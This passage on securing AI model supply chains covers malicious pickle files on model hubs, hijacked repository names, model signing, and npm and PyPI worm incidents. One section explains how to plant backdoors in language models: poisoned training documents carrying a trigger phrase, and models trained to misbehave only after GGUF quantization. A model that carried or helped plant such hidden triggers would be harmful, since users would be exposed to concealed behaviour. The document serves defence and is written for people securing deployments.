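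Most pickle scanners are static. They check the functions a file imports against a list, without running the file. A denylist names functions known to be dangerous, so it misses any that nobody has added. An allowlist names functions known to be safe and flags everything else. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) presents its allowlist as a way to block hidden payloads. The allowlist blocks most of them, but it also blocks nearly every legitimate model.

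Two studies from autumn 2026 measured the error rates. Qin and colleagues assembled 959 clean and 92 malicious models. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, measured false alarms on 252 clean models from an older public set. They also scanned 145,000 recent uploads to three hubs and found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. The last column of the table below shows how many of those 41 each static scanner missed.

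| Scanner | Clean models flagged (Qin and colleagues) | Clean models flagged (Ali and Case) | Malicious models missed (Qin and colleagues) | Malicious models missed (Ali and Case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 4.9% | 6.3% | 8.4% | 71% |
| PickleScan | 28.7% | 6.3% | 0% | 44% |
| Fickling | 99.5% | 100% | 1.2% | 20% |
| ModelAudit | Not tested | 36% | Not tested | 7% |

PickleScan's two miss rates, 0% and 44%, differ partly because Qin and colleagues counted misses only among files that a scanner could read. Seven malicious files had unusual packaging that none of their three scanners could read, so PickleScan gave no verdict on at least 7 of the 92. The recent uploads also used network functions missing from PickleScan's list and compressed formats that it could not open. A benchmark of known attacks therefore overstates how well a denylist detects new ones.

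Scanners also flag many harmless models. Among the popular models that Qin and colleagues examined, Hugging Face had labelled 21 files "unsafe", and all 21 were harmless. Most were image-recognition models that are rebuilt using getattr, a common Python function. Ali and Case ran all four static scanners on 10,000 models, and together the scanners flagged 565. Manual inspection confirmed 8 as malicious, so about 99% of the flags were wrong. Malicious models are so rare that even a scanner with a low false-alarm rate will flag mostly clean ones, and staff who see that many false alarms soon learn to ignore the label.

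Both research teams built a scanner that did better in their own tests. DITTO follows the pickle instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, then uses a language model to check whether each suspicious function is doing ordinary work. It caught all 92 malicious models and flagged 0.7% of the clean ones. However, the results depend heavily on which language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92. Most of the 24 were harmless demonstrations of an attack.

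Ali and Case's ModelShield loads and uses each model in isolation and records its system calls. It might detect, for example, a process that reads a private key and then sends a similar amount of data to an outside address. The median check took 12.3 seconds. Using each model was important because 19 of the 41 malicious models did nothing harmful until someone used them. ModelShield detected all 41, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy because it found them in the first place. It found 5 of the 8 malicious models confirmed in the 10,000-model test. It also misses Windows payloads because it runs on Linux, and it would probably have passed the Mir2k models, whose trojan runs only after a person pastes a command.

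One of the 41 was a repository that supposedly held a Qwen2 model that should need about 300 MB of weights. Its weights file was only 10.2 kB, so checking the file size would have given users reason not to load it. The file opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker type commands on the victim's machine. None of Hugging Face's scanners flagged it, and it had 108 downloads in three days.

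This kind of attack is several years old. JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in February 2024, including one that opened a reverse shell. A year later, the security firm ReversingLabs found two models in which attackers had compressed the pickle data in a format PickleScan could not open. They had also broken the file just after the harmful instructions, which ran before Python reached the error. Hugging Face removed both models, and PickleScan's developers updated it to handle broken files. In 2026, attackers were still getting past PickleScan with other kinds of packaging.

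### When a model's name changes hands

A scan applies to particular files, but applications usually request a model by name, such as example-org/example-base-8b. In September 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, described how such a name can end up pointing to someone else's files. If the owner deleted the example-org account, anyone could register that account name and upload a different model as example-base-8b. Every application that still requested the model by name would then download the new owner's files.

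When an owner moves a model to another account, Hugging Face redirects the old name to the new location, so old code keeps working and nobody has a reason to change it. If the owner later deletes the old account, an attacker can register the account name and publish a model under the old name, which the old code will then load. Unit 42 demonstrated the attack on models that Google's and Microsoft's cloud catalogues listed by name, and gained access to the environments that ran them. Google then began daily checks for models whose original accounts had disappeared.

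Pinning to a commit hash prevents this. Hugging Face stores each repository with Git, a version-control system that gives every saved state, or commit, a hash computed from its contents and history. An attacker who takes over the name can't produce different files with the same hash. If the new repository lacks the original commit, the download fails, and if the attacker has copied it, the retailer gets the original files. A branch name such as "main" gives no such protection, because the repository's owner can move it. In Hugging Face's Python library, a pinned download might look like this, with an invented name and hash:

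```python
model = AutoModelForSequenceClassification.from_pretrained(
    "example-org/example-base-8b",
    revision="4f1c2a9e7b3d5068c1e2f4a6b8d0937152ac6e8f",
    use_safetensors=True,
    trust_remote_code=False,
)
```

The last two settings make the library load only safetensors weights and refuse to run Python files from the repository. The hash shows that the files have not changed, but they may have been unsafe when the team pinned them. A team that first pinned a Mir2k model on 27 November would have pinned the harmful template.

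### Behaviour planted in the weights

A model can pass every check so far and still contain a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. An attacker can plant one by adding poisoned examples to the training data. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a certain percentage of that data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successful backdoor made the model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained the trigger. The attack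 was unreliable with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest model had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text.

Gibberish is easy to notice and does little harm, and the study does not establish that 250 documents would plant a more complicated behaviour or work on much larger models. But the researchers also found that when they fine-tuned an existing model, meaning trained it further for a particular purpose, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. This matters to the retailer because it fine-tunes its refund sorter on past requests written by customers, and one customer with many accounts could write several hundred. The retailer should limit how many training examples come from any one source and check who decided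 the correct answer for each.

Attackers can also use quantization to hide planted behaviour. *Mind the Gap* describes how to train a model that behaves well at full precision but misbehaves once someone converts it to GGUF, by exploiting the small rounding errors that quantization introduces. Across three models and nine types of GGUF quantization, the gap between the two versions reached 88.7 percentage points for writing insecure code and 85.0 points for inserting chosen content. A volunteer could therefore convert such a model in good faith and publish a harmful file. Testing the full-precision model would not reveal this, so the retailer has to test the exact file it will run.

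Finding a backdoor without knowing the trigger is harder. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are a million billion possible three-token triggers. At a million tests per second, trying them all would take about 32 years. In February 2026, Microsoft's researchers described a scanner that avoids this search. They noticed that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner prompts the model to reproduce pieces of its training data and looks for triggers among them. It then checks whether each candidate changes the model's output and attention (how much each token influences the others) in ways typical of a backdoor.

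The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same output, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, a true false-alarm rate as high as 20% could still produce that result. The researchers tested models with up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner needs the model's weights, so it can't check a model offered only through an API, and it works less well when the backdoor's output varies. Microsoft's researchers planted most of the backdoors themselves, so the results may not carry over to an attacker who knows how the scanner works.

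A buyer can test how a model handles the buyer's typical requests, whether it resists known kinds of manipulation, and whether the quantized version behaves like the original. The buyer can also check that the model files match the ones the maker published. But the buyer cannot confirm what the maker trained the model on or prove that it has no trigger for planted behaviour, so for that risk the choice of maker matters more than any test.

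### Accepting one model, step by step

The retailer could put the new base model through these checks in order, starting with the cheapest.

1. Follow the link from the maker's own website to the hub, and check the account's age and the size of the files. The Mir2k account was only days old and had 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected soon. The file size would have exposed the fake Qwen2 model. Download counts are no help, since one of the Mir2k models had 1,488.

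2. Download one commit by its full hash into an internal store, record the SHA-256 hash of each file, and let applications load models only from that store. This prevents the name reuse that Unit 42 described, and it stops later changes such as Mir2k's new templates. If the maker signs its models, verify the signature as well.

3. Wait two weeks from the date of that commit before using the model. Researchers found the five GGUF models and the fake Qwen2 model within a week of upload, so a team that waited would probably have learned of them in time. A backdoor in the weights could stay hidden much longer.

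4. Reject pickle files and any Python files that come with the model. This would have stopped JFrog's fake Llama model, the fake Qwen2 model and the two that ReversingLabs found. If the retailer has no alternative to a pickle file, it should run at least two scanners, then load and use the model on an isolated machine with no credentials and no internet access. It can convert the weights to safetensors there and keep only the converted copy.

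5. Extract the chat template from the downloaded file and compare it with the maker's. For a GGUF file, also check that nothing follows the last tensor. The template check would have caught all three timdedid models and both Mir2k models after 26 November, and the check for extra bytes would have caught the Mir2k models from the start. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, does both, but it was new in late November, so a careful team would read its code and run it in isolation. Making the GGUF file from the maker's safetensors weights avoids the volunteer altogether.

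6. Run the exact file on the 200 past refund requests, including the manipulation attempts, and compare the results with those of the full-precision version. This could expose the kind of attack in *Mind the Gap*, but only if the requests bring out the bad behaviour. Add a backdoor scan if a suitable tool supports the model.

7. Decide what the model may do without a person's approval. None of these checks would reliably find a well-hidden trigger, so the retailer should set a limit on automatic refunds that it could afford to lose if the model had one.

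## Signing models and verifying where they came from

The retailer's internal store holds a hash of each model file, so staff can tell whether a file has changed since they downloaded it. They can't use the hash to check whether the download matched what the maker published, because someone could have altered the files at the hub beforehand. With a signature from the maker, staff can check this too, provided the maker signed the files before they reached the hub and the retailer knows whose signature to expect.

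### Google's signing experiment on Kaggle

*Case Study* (2025), from the industry body Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), describes an attempt to build such signatures into Kaggle, Google's site for sharing datasets and models.

Different teams, and often different companies, train a base model, fine-tune it and build it into an application. Google points out that they pass the model through hubs, and that an intruder or insider could alter it at any handover. When the first stable version of OpenSSF's signing library came out in April 2025, OpenSSF noted that hubs did not show whether an uploaded model matched the one produced in training. Google, NVIDIA and the security vendor HiddenLayer led work on the library. Google's open-source security team worked with OpenSSF and Sigstore, an open-source signing project, on the Kaggle experiment.

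In the prototype, authors uploaded models as usual and the hub signed each one in the background, using the identity of the author's account. The hub stored the signature beside the model, checked it and labelled the model "signed". Access controls determined who could sign for an organisation. Users who did not want to rely on this label could check the signature themselves.

The case study concludes that the experiment "proved that model hubs can offer a verified ML ecosystem". It doesn't report how many models were signed or how many users verified one, and it gives no example of the system catching a tampered model. It also describes the signing format as integrated into Kaggle in one place and as a prototype in another. The experiment is good evidence that a hub can sign models without extra work for authors, but not that signing has stopped an attack. Sparing authors that work matters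 because extra work discourages people from signing.

The prototype signed models at upload, so it would have missed any change made between training and upload. Mihai Maruseac, the Google engineer who leads the signing project, advises makers to sign a model when they train it. The hub also confirmed the author's identity and made the signature, so an attacker who controlled the hub could have signed an altered model in the author's name. Signing eliminates the risk from a malicious hub only if the maker signs before uploading, with an identity the hub does not control, so the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) goes too far in claiming that signing completely eliminates this risk. A hub that signs by account name would also have to stop new owners from taking over deleted names, or the name reuse that Unit 42 demonstrated could produce a signature that looks right.

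### Signing a list of hashes

The experiment was based on the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as a standard in June 2025. With Sigstore, the process has five steps.

1. The maker's software computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, typically with SHA-256.
2. It writes each file's path and hash into one list, the manifest.
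3. It signs the manifest and saves the result as a separate file, often named model.sig. The model files stay as they were, so the method works with any format.
4. Sigstore records the signature in a public log.
5. Before loading the model, the user's software checks who signed the manifest and whether the signature is valid. It then hashes the files on disk and compares them with the list.

If a model's maker signs each file separately, an attacker can combine the weights from one version with the settings from another, and every signature will still be valid. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives this as a reason to sign all the files together, using a manifest that lists them. The manifest also lets users check only the files they need. For example, if a repository offers the same model in safetensors and pickle formats, a user can verify the safetensors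 files without downloading the pickle files.

### How Sigstore replaces a long-lived key

Traditionally, a maker signs with a private key that it has to keep secret for years. If the key leaks, anyone who gets it can sign anything in the maker's name until users learn to reject that key. Users also need a reliable way to get the matching public key.

Sigstore uses a new key for each signature. The maker's release system creates a pair of keys and logs in to an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub, which issues a token confirming the account. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the new public key to that identity. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. The system signs the manifest and can then discard the private key so that no one can steal it later.

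Users may download a model long after its signing certificate has expired. They can still verify it because Sigstore's public log, Rekor, holds a dated entry with the signature and certificate. The entry shows that the maker signed while the certificate was valid. Anyone can read the log, and new entries can only go at the end. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue insider who signs a model as if it came from the company. The company could find that entry in the log, but only if someone there is watching for it.

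The maker still has to protect its login account, because anyone who takes it over can get a valid certificate. Most companies already know how to protect accounts, for example with hardware security keys, but tend to have less practice with signing keys. Organisations can also use OMS with ordinary certificates, self-signed certificates or plain keys.

### Three files, one altered after signing

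Suppose the retailer downloads a signed model with three files, but someone at the hub added a line to the chat template after the maker signed the model. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| config.json | 5b1e…09 | 5b1e…09 | Match |
| chat_template.jinja | c47a…e2 | 91d0…3f | Mismatch |
| model.safetensors | 08fd…71 | 08fd…71 | Match |

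The check fails for the whole model, even though the weights are intact. In a similar Red Hat demonstration, a signed copy of an IBM Granite model failed verification after someone deleted its configuration file.

The attacker could put the new hash in the manifest, but then the maker's signature would no longer match the manifest. The attacker could also sign the new manifest with another account. That signature would be perfectly valid, so the retailer has to specify which signer it expects:

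```
model_signing verify sigstore \
  --signature model.sig \
  --identity "release@example.org" \
  --identity_provider "$MAKERS_LOGIN_SERVICE" \
  example-base-8b/
```

The retailer should get the signer's identity from the model maker's own website, because an attacker who controls the model's page on the hub could list an identity there that matches the attacker's own signature.

The attacker could also leave all three files alone and add a fourth, such as a Python script. A strict check rejects any file that is missing from the manifest, but users can turn it off. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, which applies OMS to skills, recommends the strict check for production. Yet the sample commands in NVIDIA's announcement of its signed skills include the option that ignores unsigned files. A developer who copied those commands would not detect an added script.

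Hashing a large model can take minutes. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up about 140 GB. At 0.5 GB per second on one processor core, hashing it would take 280 seconds, or nearly five minutes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) similarly puts SHA-256 verification of a 100 GB model on an ordinary processor at several minutes. Large models usually come in several files, which can be hashed in parallel, so four cores could finish the 140 GB in 70 seconds if the disk can supply 2 GB per second.

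A five-minute check matters little for a monthly download, but it is a nuisance when the retailer starts 20 extra servers during a sale and each has to verify the model before loading it. Checking only at download would be quicker, but it would miss a file that someone later changed on the retailer's own disk. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking after download and ideally again just before loading. Spoczynski and Melara at Intel propose hashing the model on the graphics processors that run it, which they expect to cut the time to seconds.

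### What a valid signature proves

The table assumes that the retailer ran a strict check and specified the right signer.

| Statement | Does a valid signature prove it? |
|---|---|
| The files are the same ones the signer listed | Yes |
| Someone with control of the signer's account or key approved the list | Yes |
| The signing took place at about the recorded time | Yes, with Sigstore's log |
| The account's rightful owner approved the list | No, a thief may have used the account |
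| The signer trained the model | No |
| The model contains no harmful code or backdoor | No |
| This is the maker's latest version | No |

A model poisoned before signing still passes verification. Google's guarantee that users can trust a signed model holds only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. The same limit applies to packages. One malicious LiteLLM release carried a valid signature, and other malicious packages have had valid provenance records. A signature on the backdoored weights in the previous section would at least identify the account that signed them.

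As the last row of the table shows, an attacker who controls a download site can offer an old version with a known flaw, and its original signature will still be valid. The retailer therefore has to check the version as well as the signer.

The organisation that signs a model may also be different from the one that made it. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* illustrates its "signed" label with a copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta made. Users verify the copy with NVIDIA's certificate, which proves that NVIDIA published the files, but they have to trust NVIDIA that the files match Meta's release. NVIDIA's instructions also tell users to download the certificate from the same catalogue service as the model, so an attacker who controlled that service might be able to replace both. The retailer should get the certificate once, confirm it through another channel and keep its own copy.

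IBM's instructions show how much verifying a model can depend on the user. For Granite models up to version 4.2, IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* tells users to check for a particular IBM email address. From version 5.0, the check uses a certificate that leads back to DigiCert, a company that issues certificates to many customers. A successful check therefore doesn't prove that IBM signed the model, so users also have to compare three long certificate fingerprints with the ones IBM lists. People are bad at such comparisons, so the retailer should have a script do them.

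### From single signatures to lineage and policy

The Coalition for Secure AI defines three maturity levels for model signing. At level 1, the maker signs the model as a single object, which shows who signed it and that it has not changed since. Level 2 links signatures so users can trace a model back to the models and data it came from. Level 3 adds signed statements about how the maker built the model and how it performed, and software checks these statements to determine whether the model may run.

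The retailer's refund sorter would reach level 1 if the retailer signed it after fine-tuning. At level 2, the signed record would also include the base model's hash and signature, and the hash of the refund requests used for training. At level 3, the retailer's servers might refuse to load any version without a signed test result of at least 186 correct decisions out of 200. This check still depends on someone running the test honestly. The Coalition treats each statement as a claim by a named party, whom users can stop trusting if the claim turns out to be false.

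A few large makers have reached level 1. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. IBM began signing its models on Hugging Face with Granite 4.0 in October 2025, although it still labels the feature experimental. HiddenLayer describes Kaggle as "actively adopting" the standard, which is vaguer than NVIDIA's statement. Neither NVIDIA nor IBM reports how many users verify the signatures.

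Level 2 is mostly still planned. In June 2025, Maruseac and colleagues listed the manifest's section for extra information as "future support", and the Coalition expected signed provenance records in later releases of the library. Parts of level 3 are available separately. Red Hat sells a tool for its OpenShift platform that automates a policy of verifying signed models before deployment, but the tool still checks level 1 signatures.

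Quantized models are one example of how incomplete lineage tracking still is. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) observes that model makers sign the full-precision weights but not the GGUF copies that volunteers make and many people run. A volunteer can sign a copy, but the signature would be valid even if the copy contained a backdoor. To confirm that a copy came from the original, a third party has to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file.

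Liu and Tsai checked whether anyone could repeat the conversion to GGUF for the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two had no GGUF weights. None of the other 198 recorded all the conditions needed to repeat it, partly because GGUF has no field for them. In a trial on four repositories, the published information was not enough to reproduce any of the files in Q4_K_M, a common four-bit format. The researchers then worked out two missing details: whether the compiler merged multiplication and addition into a single step, which affects rounding, and how each part of the model had been compressed. With both, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on x86 processors, the kind in most servers.

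The count is zero more because records are poor than because the task is impossible. For comparison, Debian, a version of Linux, can reproduce more than 96% of its packages from source. Repeating the conversion would not expose the attack in *Mind the Gap*, because the harmful behavior appears even when the conversion is done honestly. If the retailer makes its own GGUF file, it should first verify the model maker's signature on the full-precision weights.

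### Why organisations sign more often than they verify

Studies of ordinary software suggest that getting makers to sign may be easier than getting signatures verified. For *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security*, Kalu, Singla and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 security practitioners at 13 organisations. The table shows how many reported signing or verifying at each stage. Some described the practice as optional.

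| Stage | Sign | Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Code from the organisation's own staff | 14 | 3 |
| Output of the build | 14 | 2 |
| Packages from outside | 6, after their own review | 3 |
| Finished product | 18 | Unknown, because customers would do it |

Ten participants considered signing strong enough on its own to establish where software came from, while seven saw it as a supplement to other records. Four described it as something organisations do to meet a requirement. One participant knew of no customer who verified the company's signatures, and another thought little would happen if a colleague stopped signing code.

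Key management was the most common difficulty, which ten participants raised. Participants also described vulnerabilities, accidents and attacks that had affected their organisations, but only one of these events changed how a team signed.

The researchers found participants through a conference committee, their own contacts and recommendations. Most participants worked on security products or security teams, so other companies probably sign and verify less. The study cites an earlier measurement in which at most 0.5% of packages on npm and PyPI had signed releases.

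Sigstore is meant to solve the key management problem. In *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*, Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues examined how well it does so, reporting on 17 practitioners at 13 organisations. Thirteen of the 17 worked for organisations that used Sigstore, and six had moved to it from no signing at all. Eight praised its ease of use. Six complained about speed or limits on how many signatures the free public service would make, and six found the documentation lacking. Six also had complaints about the log, mainly that it could expose company information or did not work on isolated networks. Few participants mentioned anyone monitoring the log, although that is how a company would discover a signature made in its name.

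The two studies appear to draw on the same interviews, so they are not independent evidence. Kalu and colleagues conducted 18 interviews for the Sigstore study and left one out because the participant knew too little about the tool. The remaining participants' roles and years of experience match those in the first study almost exactly. A follow-up survey produced only seven usable responses. The interviews were also about software in general, so they are only a rough guide to how companies handle models.

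Some of the complaints matter less for models. The retailer might sign a new refund sorter once a month, so it would never reach a limit on signatures. The public log is a greater concern because each entry could show competitors that the retailer's release account had signed something. Only the retailer's own servers need to verify the refund sorter, so the retailer can sign it with an internal certificate and keep the record private. It should then set those servers to refuse any model that fails the check, because a warning in a log file is easy to ignore.

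## Choosing and updating software packages

The retailer might replace the model in its refund sorter once a month, but new versions of the packages around the model come out all the time, and automated builds often install them before anyone has looked at them. In May 2026, attackers exploited this with Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm, which is a program that copies itself from one victim to the next. When someone installed an infected package, the worm ran and searched the machine for credentials. If any of these allowed it to publish packages, it infected the packages that the victim maintained. LiteLLM's *Security Update* reports more than 170 infected npm packages and two on PyPI. OpenAI and the French model developer Mistral were among the victims.

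### How TanStack's own pipeline published malware

TanStack is an open-source project that makes JavaScript libraries for web applications. On 11 May, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes. TanStack's *Postmortem*, which Tanner Linsley wrote the same day, explains how the attacker did it.

The project used *Trusted Publishing*, which lets maintainers release packages without a long-lived key. They tell the registry which code repository and release pipeline may publish a package. When that pipeline runs, the build service (here, GitHub Actions) gives it a short-lived token that confirms its identity, and the registry accepts this token instead of a stored key. An attacker who breaks into a maintainer's laptop therefore finds no publishing key to steal.

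The attacker took a token during the few minutes when one existed. This required three weaknesses, and TanStack believes that no one of them would have been enough alone:

- An automated check of proposed changes ran a stranger's code and let it write to the project's build cache, a store of downloaded files that speeds up later builds.
- The release pipeline used the same cache, so it loaded files that the stranger's code had altered.
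- Those files ran inside the release pipeline, which had permission to request a publishing token, and read the token from the machine's memory.

The altered files sat in the cache for nearly eight hours, until a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started a release. The release failed its tests, and GitHub Actions skipped the normal publishing step. But the malware used the token to publish packages directly to npm, and did so again in a second failed run a few minutes later. TanStack concluded that Trusted Publishing lacks a review of each release. Once a project has set it up, any code that gets into the pipeline can publish.

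The malicious versions had valid provenance records because they did come from TanStack's release pipeline, as the records stated. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* cites the security vendor StepSecurity's point that a record identifies the pipeline but can't show whether the pipeline worked as intended. StepSecurity put the records at SLSA Build Level 3. That level is supposed to prevent one build from influencing another, which had happened here through the cache, so the pipeline arguably didn't qualify. A user could not have known that from checking the record. In August, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of a different package, also with valid provenance.

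TanStack had no alerts on its own releases. An outside researcher reported the malware at about 19:50 UTC, half an hour after the first malicious packages appeared. TanStack attributes some of this speed to luck, because the malware broke the project's tests and reused published attack code, which made it easier to notice. Removal was slower because npm does not let maintainers withdraw a package that other packages depend on. TanStack could only mark the versions as deprecated and wait for npm's staff to remove the files. The staff did so later that evening, according to *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*, a blog post by the vendor Rescana.

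Even a response within half an hour, which is quick for people, can be too slow to keep malicious packages out of automated builds. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that malicious code first appeared on the company's build machines at 19:21, about a minute after the first malicious packages reached npm.

### Two employee devices at OpenAI

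The TanStack attack also infected two OpenAI employees' devices, according to the company's own account, *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (13 May 2026). The attacker gained access to some of the internal code repositories that the two employees could open, and took what OpenAI calls "limited credential material" from those repositories. OpenAI does not say how many credentials the attacker took. It says the theft affected no other code or information, and that it found no evidence that anyone had reached customer data or production systems, altered its software or misused the stolen credentials.

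OpenAI isolated the devices and accounts, ended their login sessions, replaced all credentials in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted code deployment. It also hired an outside forensics firm. These are early findings, from only two days after the attack. On the same date, Grafana Labs believed it had replaced every stolen credential, but it had missed one, which an attacker began using the next day.

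The affected repositories contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its applications for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. Anyone with a copy could sign a fake ChatGPT app that appeared to come from OpenAI. The company found no sign of this, but replaced the certificates as a precaution and re-signed all its applications. Windows and iOS users did not need to do anything, but Mac users had to update by 12 June, when OpenAI planned to revoke the old certificate.

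That left the old certificate valid for another month. OpenAI explains that revoking it immediately could have made macOS block new downloads and first launches of its genuine apps. In the meantime, OpenAI stopped notarization, Apple's check of an app before distribution, for anything signed with the old certificate. By default, macOS blocks apps that haven't been notarized, so a fake would run only if the user overrode the warning. OpenAI also promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it found any misuse.

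After attackers published malicious versions of axios, a very popular JavaScript package, on 31 March, OpenAI sped up three security measures it already had under way. It strengthened protection for the credentials in its build pipeline, set package managers to refuse very new releases, and added software to check where new packages came from. It introduced these in phases, and six weeks later the two devices still lacked the new settings. OpenAI says these settings would have prevented the download. That is plausible for the setting that refuses new releases, which would have worked however convincing the package was. A check of origin alone would probably have accepted the package, because TanStack's records were valid.

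### The Mistral release that skipped the pipeline

The worm also reached a developer's device connected with Mistral, which publishes packages for calling its models. Mistral (2026) reported in an advisory that the attack produced malicious versions of four of these packages, three on npm and one on PyPI. It found no effect on its wider infrastructure.

The npm versions were public from 22:45 UTC on 11 May to 01:53 the next morning, according to GitLab's *GHSA-jgg6-4rpr-wfh7* (2026). They did no harm, because the malicious code depended on a file that did not exist. Mistral still advises users to remove them.

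The PyPI version, mistralai 2.4.6, did work. According to Averlon's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg*, it went up at about 00:05 on 12 May and came down between 03:00 and 04:00. When a program imported it on Linux, the package started a hidden process that collected credentials. LiteLLM adds that it also had a one-in-six chance of trying to delete every file on machines in certain regions.

Mistral's normal pipeline for this package used Trusted Publishing, but the attacker uploaded version 2.4.6 to PyPI by another route. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) records that this version had no matching tag, commit or release run in Mistral's code repository. A project can turn on Trusted Publishing and still accept uploads with an ordinary long-lived token. The attacker most likely used a forgotten token on the developer's device, though neither Mistral nor GitLab names the credential. A project that adopts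 Trusted Publishing therefore also needs to revoke its old tokens.

TanStack's attacker published through Trusted Publishing, while Mistral's bypassed it, so users would have needed different checks to catch the two releases. Anyone who compared PyPI with Mistral's repository could have caught the Mistral release, because the repository had no matching tag. The package manager pnpm can automate a similar check for npm packages by blocking a release that has weaker evidence of its origin than earlier releases had. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) tests this rule against the live npm registry. The rule would not have covered Mistral's PyPI package, and it is little use against a release like TanStack's, whose evidence was as strong as that of earlier releases.

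### Admitting a new package

LiteLLM, the retailer's AI gateway, can send requests to Mistral's models, but the attack on Mistral did not affect it because it calls Mistral's service directly over the web and has never included Mistral's package. Before adding any package, the retailer can ask whether the job needs it. Writing a few web requests by hand takes some work and means keeping up with the provider's changes, but the retailer then doesn't have to trust the package's publisher or that publisher's dependencies.

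Anthropic has partly automated its review of software packages, according to a customer story by Socket, which sells the package-scanning software it uses. Anthropic's staff used to review five to ten dependencies a day by hand, spending 15 minutes on each. Now a developer requests a package through an internal tool and Socket scores it. The system approves packages that meet Anthropic's thresholds and sends the rest to a person.

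Socket advertises a 95% reduction in manual review and more than five hours saved each week. The old workload comes to between 6 and 12.5 hours in a five-day week, so a five-hour saving matches a 95% cut only at the lower end of that range. The story also uses the 95% figure for both the share of reviews that Socket automated and the cut in review time. More importantly, it gives no count of malicious packages the system stopped or let through. The story is decent evidence that a large AI company runs such a gate without delaying its researchers. According to a second Socket story, *Building Secure Code with Confidence*, the product raises fewer false alarms than the tools that the coding company Replit used before.

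TanStack provides better evidence that Socket can detect attacks, because TanStack had no product to sell. Socket called Linsley and confirmed the attack just after the project began its emergency response.

### Version ranges, lock files and mirrors

The retailer can receive a different version of a package from the one it approved, because developers often request a range of versions. In npm, "^2.2.0" means version 2.2.0 or any later version below 3.0.0. A project that specified Mistral's npm package this way could have received the malicious 2.2.4 on the night of the attack without anyone at the retailer changing anything. Pinning the package to "2.2.0" prevents this.

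Pinning versions in a project's settings covers only the packages that the project names, and most packages arrive as dependencies of other packages. A lock file records the versions of both, usually with a hash of each file, and later installs use that record. The hashes matter because a PyPI release can have several files, and an attacker who stole publishing access could add another to an old, trusted release. SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026) reports that PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. No confirmed attack on PyPI had added files this way before the change.

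A lock file protects the retailer only between updates. If a developer had updated it at 01:00 on 12 May, it would have recorded the malicious version, and every later build would have requested that exact version. This is why Mistral tells users to search their lock files, as well as their caches, container images and private mirrors.

A private mirror is a company's own copy of the packages it uses. It keeps builds running when the public source disappears. PyPI quarantined the whole mistralai project after the attack, so users could not rely on PyPI even for the safe versions. However, a mirror may keep offering a malicious file after the registry has deleted it.

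A company can also enforce its rules through a proxy between its staff and the public registries. Jurković (2026), in *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old*, describes one that blocks npm and PyPI releases less than seven days old. It blocked 71 downloads in its first twelve days. Those Jurković examined were ordinary releases of common tools, so the proxy had caused some inconvenience and had not yet stopped a known attack.

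A proxy would have suited OpenAI's problem. Settings on individual devices protect only the devices that have them, while a proxy covers everyone from the first day if the network blocks direct access to the public registries. Without that block, developers can bypass the proxy.

### Blocking code at installation

The TanStack malware ran while the package was being installed, before anyone used it. npm packages can include scripts that run during installation, and the infected versions fetched theirs from a GitHub repository. Legitimate packages use these scripts for tasks such as compiling code for the user's machine.

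Since version 12, released on 8 July 2026, npm runs install scripts only for packages the project has approved. It also blocks dependencies that come from code repositories instead of the registry (Trent, 2026, *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*). Either change would have stopped the TanStack packages from running their malware in this way. The retailer can adopt both for its chat page with little effort, since few packages need an install script.

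Neither change would have stopped an attack like the one on Mistral's PyPI package, where the malicious code ran when a program imported the package. An application has to import a package to use it, so code that runs on import can't be turned off the way code that runs on installation can. Now that npm has changed its default, attackers also have a reason to run their code on import instead.

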